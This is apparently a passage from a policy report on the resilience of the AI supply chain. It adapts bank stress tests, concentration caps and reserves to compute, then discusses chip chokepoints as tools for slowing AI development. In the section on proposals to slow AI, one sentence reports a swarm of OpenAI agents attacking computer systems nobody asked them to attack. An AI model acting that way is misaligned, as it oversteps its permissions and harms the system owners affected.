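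The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) has a similar focus. It covers the risk of a fall in AI share prices, the growing debt of AI companies, and cyberattacks. The committee also discussed whether data centres would get power in time and how fast chips would lose value, but it treated both as risks to those who financed them. A power shortage that delayed a data centre would matter to the committee because the owner might default. A test of lenders would not measure the effect on a hospital waiting for that data centre's capacity.

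European officials have done more on cables. In 2025 a European Commission expert group published risk scenarios for subsea cables and guidance for governments on stress-testing the cables. Such a test can show whether users could still reach distant accelerators after several cables broke, but not whether enough accelerators would be running.

None of these exercises traces the loss of a factory, a gas or a mineral through to the resulting shortage of AI services, though governments or companies may have done this privately. The war games of a Taiwan blockade come close. They calculated how long the island's fuel would last, but not how much AI capacity the world would have left.

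It is also unclear who would be responsible for such a test. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviews the criticism that the EU's digital laws lack the explicit mandates and indicators that financial regulators have for systemic risk. The EU's AI Act uses the term "systemic risk", but presumes that risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A packaging plant falls outside that definition, no matter how many of those models depend on it.

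### A year without new accelerators

A simple version of the test needs only a few numbers. Epoch AI (2026), in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales keep growing at that rate and few chips are retired, installed capacity will eventually grow at the same rate. Suppose, then, that installed capacity is 100 units today and is planned to reach 250 in a year.

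Suppose deliveries of new accelerators stop for 12 months. Capacity stays at 100 units, which is 40 percent of the planned level. If a tenth of the existing machines fail during the year and nobody can replace them, capacity falls to 90 units, or 36 percent of the planned level.

| Months after deliveries stop | Planned capacity | Capacity left, with failures | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
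| 3 | 126 | 97 | 77% |
| 6 | 158 | 95 | 60% |
| 9 | 199 | 92 | 46% |
| 12 | 250 | 90 | 36% |

The table starts when deliveries stop, which would be some time after a chip factory did.

A power failure or an attack that stopped data centres with a fifth of all capacity would cut the total from 100 units to 80 within minutes. This would leave 80 percent of planned capacity, compared with 36 percent in the other scenario, but it would stop services that people were already using.

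### Who gets the remaining capacity

A bank's pass mark is a ratio of capital to assets. For AI, a reasonable pass mark is the share of essential uses that would keep running. Suppose hospitals, payment systems, power grids and other essential users need 30 of today's 100 units, and will need 60 of the 250 planned for next year. Set the pass mark at 90 percent of their needs. Whether the system passes after the 12-month halt depends on how its owners share out the remaining 90 units:

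| Sharing rule | Units for essential uses | Share of their needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential uses first | 60 | 100% | Pass |
| Same percentage cut for everyone | 22 | 36% | Fail |
| Existing contracts first, with 70 units promised to AI developers for training | At most 20 | 33% | Fail |

The hardware is the same in all three cases, so a test that reported only the 90 units would not show whether hospitals would be safe. Assuming that essential users would get capacity first might hide the problem, because cloud contracts do not necessarily favour a hospital over a company that reserved more capacity, and a price increase would favour whoever could pay.

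Suddenly losing a fifth of capacity has a similar but milder effect. Essential users still get all 30 units they need if they have priority, but only 24, or 80 percent, if everyone takes the same cut. Even with priority, if 10 of their 30 units ran at the lost sites and took two days to move, essential services would run at two-thirds of their normal level for those two days. The pass mark therefore needs a deadline as well as a percentage, such as 90 percent of essential needs met within four hours.

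Bank supervisors also run stress tests backwards. A reverse stress test starts with failure and looks for the conditions that would cause it, as Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain. In this example, one can ask how long deliveries could stop before even a system that put essential uses first ran out of capacity for them. If essential needs double each year and a tenth of machines fail each year, the two meet after t years, when

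30 × 2ᵗ = 100 × 0.9ᵗ

The limit is about 18 months. It would be about 28 months if better software doubled the work each accelerator could do.

This 18-month time to survive can be compared with the recovery times in earlier sections. The system would easily survive a three-day stoppage like the one at TSMC after the 2024 earthquake. A disruption of 15 to 20 months, the time TSMC needs for its new factory in Tainan, would be about the limit. If a war destroyed TSMC's Taiwanese factories, essential users would run short under any sharing rule. All the starting figures except the growth rate are invented, so the 18 months is only an illustration. An official test would need to measure essential use, which is hard because a cloud company may not know what its customers' software does.

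### Secret suppliers and unknown odds

Companies have good reasons to hide who supplies them, since a rival could approach the same supplier and an attacker could learn which plant to hit. Simchi-Levi and colleagues found that car-industry suppliers had long been reluctant to give carmakers details about their own suppliers. A survey that Hur and Samtani cite found that most companies understood their supply risks only as far as their direct suppliers. Even the Hungarian researchers, who had a whole country's tax records, could not publish the names of the 32 firms.

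Researchers have found partial ways around this. Reisch, Heiler and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring supply networks from mobile phone data*, used telephone records to reconstruct links between firms across a whole country, because very few countries have data like Hungary's. Salkić, Fichtl and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Approach to Constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains*, used a language model to extract risks and opportunities from the public reports of five chip-industry companies. This produced a ranked list of more than 76,000 items, with trade restrictions as the main shared risk. The risk rankings agreed only moderately with experts' rankings, and public reports are unlikely to disclose the locations of plants that a company cannot replace.

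A test based on Ford's approach needs less confidential data. A regulator could first ask each cloud company, chip designer and factory how long it could last without each important input. It would need details of a supplier's own suppliers only where the answer was short. Each company could report in confidence, and the regulator could publish the combined results. But the regulator would need the legal power to demand the answers, and the powers over critical third parties cover only designated suppliers to the financial sector.

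A stress test can be run even though nobody knows the chance of a blockade or a fire at Zeiss. American supervisors described the recession in their 2009 stress test as a what-if exercise rather than a forecast. The Ford team deliberately calculated the damage before considering probabilities, because it reasoned that damage usually depends on how long a site is out of action, whatever the cause.

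Probabilities matter when someone has to pay for a remedy, but a rough limit can be enough. If a buffer costs $1 billion a year and would prevent a loss of $50 billion, it is worth buying when the chance of the event is above 2 percent a year. People who disagree about whether the chance is 5 percent or 15 percent can still agree to buy it. If the buffer were worth buying only above 8 percent, the stress test could not settle their disagreement.

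### Why a stock of parts is not capital

The most serious objection is that AI has nothing like bank capital. Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the Federal Reserve but write in a personal capacity, make this argument about the harm AI agents can do. They say capital works because losses share a common unit, a dollar of capital offsets a dollar of loss from any source, and money can compensate for a financial loss afterwards. They argue that none of this holds for an agent that leaks data or destroys records.

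Their argument applies in part to physical supply. Suppose an accelerator maker has enough substrates for 90 days, processors for 60 and memory for 20. Production stops after 20 days, when the memory runs out. Buying another 100 days of substrates would raise the value of its stocks but would not extend production. A bank, by contrast, can use any of its capital to cover any of its losses.

Irreversible losses are less of a problem. A factory can make up some lost production later, and a company that receives its accelerators six months late can still use them. But patients whose hospital lost a service in the meantime may suffer harm that can't be undone.

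A stress test can set a separate pass mark for each input that has no quick substitute, requiring stocks and alternatives to last longer than the supplier would need to recover. The resulting list of weak points would be harder to summarise than a bank's 4 percent capital ratio, but a company could use it to decide what to buy. Regulators would still have no remedy as fast as the Treasury's in 2009, when it could provide banks with capital within days. No government can produce a lithography machine or a packaging line that quickly, so any physical remedy has to exist before the test scenario happens.

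### Passing the wrong test

A pass can also make people less careful. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia comfortably passed a Europe-wide stress test. By October it needed a government rescue, after lenders grew worried about its holdings of southern European government bonds and stopped funding it. The test had mainly measured whether banks had enough capital, but Dexia ran out of cash. Bernanke acknowledged that the American test left out operational, liquidity and reputational risks, and told banks to test those themselves.

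An AI stress test could go wrong in the same way by removing one input at a time. Before 2026, a planner might have calculated that chipmakers could survive the loss of Qatar's helium by using their stocks, and that Taiwan could survive the loss of Qatar's natural gas by buying from other countries. Each answer would have been roughly right on its own, but the helium and the gas came from the same site and left through the same strait, so they were lost together. A better scenario would start with an event, such as the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and remove every input the event would cut off.

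## Concentration limits and required reserves

A stress test can show that a company depends too heavily on one supplier, but it does not require the company to change. Banks therefore also face fixed limits on how much they may lend to one borrower, and they must hold capital and cash in reserve. The European Union has set a similar but weaker limit for minerals. Such limits are hardest to apply to the riskiest AI inputs, because a buyer can comply only if another supplier exists.

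### The 25 percent rule for banks

Ordinary capital rules require more capital against riskier loans, but they do not protect a bank against one very large default because they assume that its lending is spread over countless small loans. The Basel Committee's *Large exposures*, part of the international banking standards, fills this gap by limiting a bank's exposure to any one counterparty to 25 percent of its Tier 1 (core) capital. A bank with $40 billion of Tier 1 capital may therefore lend one company at most $10 billion. If the company repays nothing, the bank still has $30 billion of that capital.

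The limit between two of the world's most important banks is 15 percent, or $6 billion in this example, because the failure of one could bring down others. A bank that breaks a limit must tell its supervisor immediately and correct the breach quickly.

Borrowers that would probably fail together count as one borrower. They may have the same owner, or one may sell much of its output to another and be unable to find other customers. The rule also covers borrowers that get most of their funding from the same source and could not replace it. A bank may treat such borrowers separately if it can show that one of them would find new partners in time.

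The limit is based on how large a possible loss is relative to the bank's capital, not its total lending. If the bank in the example has lent $600 billion, its largest permitted loan is less than 2 percent of that total. Capping a company's purchases from one cloud at 25 percent would therefore miss the point of the rule. A closer equivalent would compare the work the company would lose if that cloud failed with the work it could move elsewhere or do without.

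### Extra capital and 30 days of cash

The largest banks must also hold more capital than others, because their failure would do more damage. FSB's *2025 List of Global Systemically Important Banks* (2025), from the international body that coordinates financial regulators, sorts them into groups using indicators such as size and complexity. According to S&P Global (2025), the list has 29 banks. The capital surcharge is 1 percent of risk-weighted assets for the lowest group, 1.5 percent for the next and 2 percent for the third. The Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved from 1.5 to 2 percent that year. For a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, that move would require another $5 billion of capital. The surcharge makes failure less likely and gives a bank some reason not to grow more complex.

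Capital does not help a bank that runs out of cash, as Dexia did. The liquidity coverage ratio deals with this danger:

liquid assets ÷ net cash outflow over 30 days of stress ≥ 100%

If depositors and lenders would withdraw $50 billion in a bad month while borrowers repaid $20 billion, the bank needs $30 billion in cash or assets it can sell quickly. Supervisors let banks draw on this reserve in a crisis, since it would otherwise be useless.

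The ratio sets the minimum time a bank must be able to survive on its reserves, much as a factory might run on its stock of helium. The thirty-day minimum gives the bank and its central bank time to find a solution. No single minimum would suit all physical inputs, because their recovery times range from days for a cooling plant to years for a large transformer.

### Europe's 65 percent benchmark

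Under the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, no more than 65 percent of the EU's supply of any strategic raw material should come from a single outside country by 2030, whether as ore or at any stage of processing. The limit covers 17 materials, including gallium, germanium and tungsten.

The Act is law, but this figure is a benchmark that nobody has to meet. The European Court of Auditors' *Critical raw materials for the energy transition* (2026) reports that governments and companies broadly welcomed the Act's targets as long as they stayed non-binding. The auditors found no reasoning behind the targets in any public or internal Commission document.

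Five materials exceeded the benchmark in the auditors' figures. China supplied 97 percent of the EU's processed magnesium, 71 percent of its gallium and around three-quarters of its rare earths for magnets. Chile supplied 79 percent of the EU's processed lithium, and Türkiye 99 percent of its mined boron. Progress up to 2026 is hard to judge from these numbers because the magnesium and gallium figures are the same as the Commission's data for 2016 to 2020, before China restricted gallium exports.

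The EU had signed 14 raw-material partnerships by June 2025, half of them with countries that score poorly on governance. The Commission does not measure how much extra supply they bring, and the auditors concluded that efforts to diversify had "yet to produce tangible results". European companies remained exposed. After China began requiring licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, 22 of these companies reported that Chinese authorities had approved only 19 of their 141 applications by early September.

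The 65 percent benchmark applies to each strategic material separately, which gives it one advantage over the Act's other targets, for mining, processing and recycling within the EU. Those targets are totals across all strategic materials, so high output of one can hide low output of another.

The 65 percent limit is still loose. If one country supplies 65 percent of a material, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is at least 4,225 (65²), more than twice the level that American authorities consider highly concentrated. If that country stopped exporting, European factories would have about a third of their usual supply.

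### Looking through three clouds

A company that uses three clouds may appear well diversified. If it sends 60 percent of its AI work to one, 30 percent to another and 10 percent to the last, its index for clouds is

60² + 30² + 10² = 4,600

But if all three clouds run on chips from one manufacturer, the company's index at the manufacturing layer is 100², or 10,000. Splitting the work more evenly, at 40/30/30, would reduce the cloud index to 3,400 but leave the manufacturing index at 10,000.

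A look-through rule would require the company to calculate its dependence at each layer. For each chip manufacturer, the company would multiply each cloud's share of its work by the manufacturer's share of that cloud's chips, and add the results. If the smallest cloud got half of its chips from a second manufacturer, that manufacturer would account for 5 percent of the company's work (10% × 50%), and the index would fall slightly, to 95² + 5² = 9,050. Moving to the 40/30/30 split would now help at both layers, because it would raise the second manufacturer's share to 15 percent and lower the index to 7,450.

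Banks already do this when they invest through funds. The Basel Committee requires a bank to identify any asset inside a fund that exposes it to a loss of 0.25 percent or more of its Tier 1 capital, and to add that exposure to its other exposures to the same counterparty. If the bank cannot find out what a larger investment contains, it must assign the money to an "unknown client". All such investments are added together as if they were loans to that one client, and the total is subject to the 25 percent limit.

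An unknown-supplier rule could work well for AI, where companies keep their suppliers secret. All cloud providers that refused to say where their chips came from would share one limit, which would give their customers a reason to press for an answer. Tracing every layer of suppliers would be too much work for a small company, so a rule would need a threshold like the banks' 0.25 percent.

### Why companies buy too little backup

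A company already has a reason to protect itself against a failed supplier, so requiring a limit or reserve needs some further justification. The main one is that much of the benefit of this protection goes to others. Suppose a factory could arrange a backup supplier for $3 million a year, and has a 2 percent chance each year of needing it. If it needed the backup and didn't have one, the factory would lose $100 million and its customers another $400 million. The backup would save the factory an average of only $2 million a year, so the factory doesn't buy it, although the average saving for the factory and its customers together would be $10 million a year.

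Elliott, Golub and Leduc (2022), in *Supply Network Formation and Fragility*, studied what happens when a whole economy makes such choices. In their model, a firm needs m specialised inputs and has n possible suppliers of each. Every supply link works with probability x. If a share r of the firms one step upstream can produce, the share of firms that can produce at the next step is

[1 − (1 − x × r)ⁿ]ᵐ

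The inner part is the chance that at least one supplier of an input delivers, and the power m reflects the firm's need for every input. With two inputs, two suppliers of each and ten steps, 97 percent of firms at the end of the chain can produce if each link is 90 percent reliable. If each link is only 80 percent reliable, 42 percent can produce, and three more steps would reduce that to 8 percent. With one input per step, about 94 percent could still produce at 80 percent reliability. In very long chains, the drop becomes so steep that a tiny loss of reliability stops nearly all production.

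Firms in the model can pay for more reliable links, but each firm stops when the cost exceeds its own benefit. A firm with reliable suppliers can also rely on their precautions instead of taking its own. A planner who counted everyone's losses would never leave the network at the edge of the cliff, but for a range of moderately productive economies, firms' own choices leave it there, even if they know that a shock may come.

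The model fits the AI supply chain only in part. It assumes many small firms, none of which matters much alone, whereas the AI chain depends on TSMC and ASML. A buyer of EUV machines cannot strengthen its links to a second maker, because ASML is the only one. In the model, firms in very productive networks invest enough to stay clear of the cliff, and AI chipmakers were extremely profitable in 2026. But one fragile input endangers everything that depends on it, and small producers of gallium or chemicals may not earn enough to pay for much backup. The theory therefore supports helping particular weak suppliers more than imposing a uniform rule on every company.

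### When spreading risk makes failures coincide

A limit can also have a harmful side effect. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) showed that diversification makes each bank safer but can make a system-wide crisis more likely, because banks come to own the same assets.

Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, set out the calculation for two banks and two unrelated assets. Each asset ends up with a value anywhere between 0 and s, all equally likely, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than d. With one asset each, a bank fails with probability d/s and both fail with probability d²/s². If both banks hold half of each asset, their holdings are identical, so they always fail together, with probability 2d²/s². When d is a tenth of s, the results are:

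| Chance of failure | One asset each | Half of each asset |
|---|---|---|
| A particular bank | 10% | 2% |
| Both banks together | 1% | 2% |

Diversification is worthwhile if a joint failure is not too much worse than two separate failures. Suppose one bank's failure causes a loss of 1 unit, and a joint failure causes a loss of 2 + K. The average loss is 0.20 + 0.01K before diversification and 0.04 + 0.02K after it, so diversification reduces the average loss when K is below 16.

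Cadenas and colleagues accept Wagner's calculation but object to his measure of risk. Banks and regulators often use value at risk, the loss a bank should exceed only with a small probability, and by that measure diversification usually makes the system safer. Their objection is weaker for AI users. If hospitals and banks lose their AI services on the same day, they compete for the same spare machines, so it matters how many lose service together as well as how much each one loses.

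Limiting how much a company relies on one cloud provider can make the company less safe if it has no spare capacity. Suppose two clouds each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious outage in a given year, and for simplicity any two outages in the same year overlap. If two companies each use a different cloud, each has a 10 percent chance of stopping, and the chance that both stop is 1 percent. Now suppose a rule makes both companies split their work equally between the clouds. If each can run its essential work on half its usual capacity, it stops only when both clouds fail, which has a probability of 1 percent. But if each needs all of its capacity, both companies stop whenever either cloud fails, so the chance that both stop rises from 1 percent to 19 percent (1 − 0.9²).

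### Which layers could meet a cap

The average buyer's dependence on a supplier equals that supplier's share of the market, so all buyers can stay below 65 percent only if the largest supplier's market share is below 65 percent. Akimitsu's figures allow a rough test of this condition. Where he gives an index but not the largest company's share, that share can be at most the square root of the index.

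| Market or step | Largest share | Could every buyer stay under 65%? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 19% | Yes |
| Cloud infrastructure | At most 38% | Yes |
| Chip-design software | At most 45% | Yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | 57%, or 79% for South Korea | By company, but not by country |
| Advanced packaging | 90% | No |
| Gallium production | 99% | No |
| EUV lithography machines | 100% | No |

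Cloud customers could meet a cap, but they would have to pay to keep copies of data in two places and to employ people who know both systems. In a year of shortage, the second cloud might have no accelerators to sell.

A cap on packaging would be destructive if it took effect at once. TSMC's competitors now do 10 percent of the packaging. If their share had to be at least 35 percent, total output could be at most 29 percent of today's level (10 ÷ 0.35), and the world would lose 71 percent of its new AI accelerators. For TSMC to comply without cutting its output, its competitors would have to increase theirs almost fivefold. A cap that fell slowly over many years might encourage that growth, but only if buyers believed that governments would enforce it.

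ASML is the only supplier of EUV machines, so any cap below 100 percent would amount to a ban. Banking has a precedent for exempting suppliers that nobody can avoid. The Basel Committee's 25 percent limit does not apply to banks' dealings with clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a financial trade. Banks must still report these dealings, and the exemption covers only clearing houses that a regulator supervises under international standards. A similar exemption for ASML and TSMC's packaging lines would make sense only if an authority also checked how quickly they could recover from a disruption. Neither the British nor the European list of critical suppliers provides for such checks.

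### Stockpiles, spare capacity and second suppliers

Where a concentration cap cannot work, users need a way to survive a loss of supply. AEI recommends a mix of mineral reserves, second suppliers that customers have approved in advance, and investment in selected new capacity. The costs of these measures vary greatly.

Stockpiles suit materials that are cheap and keep well, such as gallium. Helium is cheap but expensive to store. Kinaxis, a supply-chain software company, puts the helium for an advanced wafer at roughly $10, against about $15,000 for the wafer itself. A factory making 20,000 wafers a month would use about $200,000 of helium a month, while a single container for liquid helium can cost $1 million and take 18 months to make. Liquid helium boils away within weeks, so a rule requiring a 90-day reserve would force factories to build high-pressure gas storage or share a cavern.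 In April, Taiwan's chip industry association asked the government to maintain a strategic supply of helium and natural gas, according to IBS Electronics' *Taiwan chip industry urges helium and natural gas stockpiles, backs nuclear restarts*.

Finished chips are harder to stockpile because there are so many kinds. *An “Open Foundational” Chip Design Standard and Buyers’ Group* (Newkirk, 2025) proposes a shared design standard for simpler chips and a group of buyers that would create a reserve of them. Standard designs would let one stock serve many customers. AI accelerators are a poor fit for such a reserve because they differ between makers and newer models soon overtake them. If they lost 30 percent of their value each year, a $1 billion reserve would lose $300 million in the first year.

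Spare factories cost far more. Ford (2023), in *An Insurance Policy for Dependence of US Supply Chains on Foreign Providers*, argues that the United States should diversify some chipmaking to limit the damage from a disruption and give the country a base from which to expand. The American CHIPS Act provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories. One of TSMC's new Arizona factories may cost $25 billion, so the subsidies would pay for fewer than two. ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller*, an interview with the programme's former chief economist and a historian of the industry, explains that the Act was never meant to end US dependence on Taiwan.

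An idle $25 billion factory that lasted ten years would cost $2.5 billion a year before wages. It would also be a poor reserve, because engineers raise yields by making chips in volume. A factory that normally ran at 80 percent of its capacity would keep its engineers in practice and could raise output quickly.

A customer that already buys some of its chips from a second supplier avoids the long approval process in an emergency. American Affairs, a policy journal, described reports that Nvidia and Qualcomm were considering moving many of their 2-nanometer designs from TSMC to Samsung, despite Samsung's lower yields. If 70 percent of one company's chips worked and 50 percent of the other's, and wafers cost the same, each working chip from the second would cost 40 percent more. Buying a fifth of all chips there would raise the average cost by 8 percent, plus the expense of designing each chip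 twice. For that premium, the customer gets a supply of chips that doesn't depend on TSMC, but the second supplier could replace all the lost chips only if it had a lot of free capacity.

Priority rules cost almost nothing until a government uses them. The US Defense Production Act already lets the government put orders it considers essential for national defence ahead of others, and the EU's Chips Act allows something similar for certain subsidised chip factories in a crisis. A rule for computing could require cloud providers to pause some training runs so that hospitals and payment systems keep their AI services. It would add no capacity, and the developers whose runs were paused would bear the cost. It could also discourage preparation, since a hospital that expects priority has less reason to pay for a backup. Governments could reduce that problem by giving priority only to users that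 have tested their own backups.

### Proposals for AI suppliers

Recent proposals to apply banking rules to AI are still general. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that watches for financial crises, warns that a few AI providers could become single points of failure. It suggests adjusting banks' capital and liquidity requirements, and making AI providers and users bear an appropriate share of the risk. But financial supervisors have no general authority over AI developers, so the banks that use their models would have to hold most of the extra capital. That capital could cover losses after an outage, but it could not keep the service running.

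Nagaraj and Lee call for limits on shared dependence on any single foundation model, a large general-purpose model on which companies build other products. They argue that adding more AI agents gives no protection against a fault in the model the agents all use, and that monitoring cannot remove the risk. They do not give a percentage for the limits.

A limit on reliance on any one AI model would have to apply to the whole financial system. If 20 banks each split their work equally between the same two models, every bank would satisfy a 50 percent cap, yet a fault in either model would affect all 20. A system-wide cap would avoid this by making some banks choose other models, but a regulator would have to decide which banks must switch and whether they could accept a less capable model.

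A surcharge on the largest AI suppliers could take the form of spare accelerators instead of money. The reserve would be safer if competitors held it. A supplier's own spare machines would help if it lost one building, but a software fault or a cyberattack could disable them along with the rest. If a supplier with 30 percent of the world's accelerators failed, its competitors would need to have 43 percent of theirs free to replace all the lost machines (30 ÷ 70). If only three-tenths of the lost work were essential, 13 percent would be enough (9 ÷ 70). The large supplier could pay its competitors to keep those machines idle, or to use them only for training runs that they could interrupt at short notice.

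## When a chokepoint is also a safety control

Spreading AI's supply over more firms makes accidental interruptions to services less likely, but it may also make dangerous AI harder to stop. A government that controls the only source of a necessary input can deny it to a developer, and several proposals for slowing or halting AI development depend on that power.

### Why hardware is easier to control than software

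*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through its hardware. Developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power (compute) to train a model. Anyone can copy data or an algorithm, but an accelerator has to be manufactured, shipped and installed. A large training run needs thousands of accelerators, which are hard to hide. A seller can refuse to deliver them, and an inspector can count them. Few companies can make them, and Nvidia alone had more than 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

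The paper rates the inputs to training, and the finished model, on these four properties:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to withhold | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to measure | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

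These are judgements rather than measurements, but a short calculation supports the one on measurement. Suppose an inspector finds 10,000 accelerators, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. In 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they can perform at most

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7.8 million = 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations

At a more realistic 40 percent of full speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵, three times the level at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The inspector can work this out without access to the developer's code.

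Sastry and colleagues see three uses for such knowledge. Governments could find out who is able to train the largest models, for instance through an international chip registry. They could steer computing power towards some projects or slow the overall pace of development. They could also enforce rules, such as requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Sastry and colleagues favour controls on development as well as use, because a finished model needs far fewer machines to run than to train, and thieves can copy it.

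The paper acknowledges limits to this argument. Better algorithms reduce the compute a given model needs, and some narrow but dangerous models need little to begin with. Changes in the supply chain could also make compute harder to govern, and adding suppliers, a goal of resilience policy, is one such change.

### American controls in late 2026

US export controls already rely on these properties, although they aim to hold back China rather than to stop unsafe models. Since October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, has restricted sales of advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment to China. For lithography, the United States also depends on the Dutch government, which licenses ASML's exports. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China, and since 2023 the Netherlands has also required licences for ASML's more advanced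 DUV machines.

Chinese companies could still rent restricted accelerators in other countries. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 addresses this gap, and BIS (2026) describes its purpose as stopping companies from getting around the limits on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the main changes:

- Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
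- Advanced accelerators bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its controls on the weights of AI models, the numbers that a model learns in training.

None of the changes the law firm lists concerns lithography machines.

The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, its main accelerator of 2023, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, which is tiny compared with the largest American sites. Linked data centres count as one.

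Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS cannot easily switch off a server in Malaysia, but it can stop the owner from getting more. It is using its control over the supply of new chips to govern the use of those already installed.

How well the controls work is uncertain. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarises estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power had reached China, over one and a half times the power supply for computing at xAI's Colossus 2. The firm also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business that the new rule had delayed or cancelled. If these estimates are roughly right, hardware is still hard to withhold, though easier than software.

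### Proposals to slow or stop AI development

A halt would rely on hardware controls most heavily. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Owners would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a monitored facility, and inspectors would monitor chip production. Such a treaty is imaginable because a few factories make nearly all the chips. If hundreds of small workshops could make them, nobody could be confident of having found every cluster.

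Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants a slowdown but opposes a halt. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), were that AI was speeding up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed starting with outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, as some bank supervisors do inside banks. Democracies would then coordinate with one another and later, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within hours.

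*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which Amodei published on November 30, turns this into five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine each model. The government can block its release, its internal use or its training.
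3. Outside evaluators get roughly the access that employees have.
4. A waiting period applies before a much stronger model may help to develop later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) gives the suggested wait as 60 to 90 days. If a developer produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would let each model help with research for only half that time. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and moved the start of its next training run from November to January.

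Most of this plan depends on a few American developers obeying the law, so it needs no chokepoint. But Amodei's answer to the worry that China would catch up does need one, because it relies on strict controls on chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access.

Other companies made related proposals the same day. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans, and for developers to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a British call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI.

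Amodei's plan has critics on several sides, including David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council. VandeHei and Allen quote him calling it "regulatory capture" because large companies can absorb fixed compliance costs that smaller ones cannot. Varying the rules by developer size would partly address this objection. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill, does so and focuses on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

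Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry regulate itself and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A general slowdown could preserve its lead. That is a good reason for a government to set the pace. Amodei also wants this, writing that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but considers Anthropic's own safety standards "woefully inadequate" and its decision to keep racing a bad bargain.

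Outside the company, the proposals met a "chilly reception", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). Congress had passed no new law by early December. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but a political scientist told Stanton that he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation.

### What a second supplier costs in control

A country with a monopoly at one step of the chain can limit the supply of AI chips on its own. Once a second country can do the same work, both have to agree. Suppose each of n countries could supply the whole world. Let p be each one's chance of losing its production in a given year, and a the chance that its government would join a safety limit. If these are independent, the chance of losing all supply is pⁿ and the chance that the limit holds is aⁿ. With p at 5 percent:

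| Supplying countries | All supply lost | Limit holds if a = 90% | Limit holds if a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 90% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 81% | 25% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 73% | 13% |

Adding a second supplier makes a total loss of supply 20 times less likely, but it also makes the safety limit less likely to hold. The reduction is only a tenth if the new supplier's government would probably cooperate, and half if that government is as likely to refuse as to agree.

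The number of governments that control the supply chain matters more for enforcing a limit on AI than the number of factories. TSMC's plants in Arizona add protection against an earthquake in Taiwan without adding a government that has to agree, because a global limit would need American consent anyway. An independent Chinese supply chain would add a government that might refuse.

Export controls give China a strong reason to build that chain. It has spent heavily on its own EUV programme, and SemiAnalysis expects the new remote-access rule to push Chinese developers towards training in China. China set out to make its own chips years before 2022, but the controls made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese toolmakers guaranteed customers. Akimitsu argues that industrial policy can change how concentrated mineral refining is. It could probably do the same for lithography, though much more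 slowly. An export control may therefore delay China by years but leave the countries that impose it with less control afterwards.

Using the chip chokepoint as a safety control also complicates diplomacy. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the chip controls. China might ask for chips in return for cooperation, and each one it received would make a later limit harder to enforce.

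### The dangers of keeping one supplier

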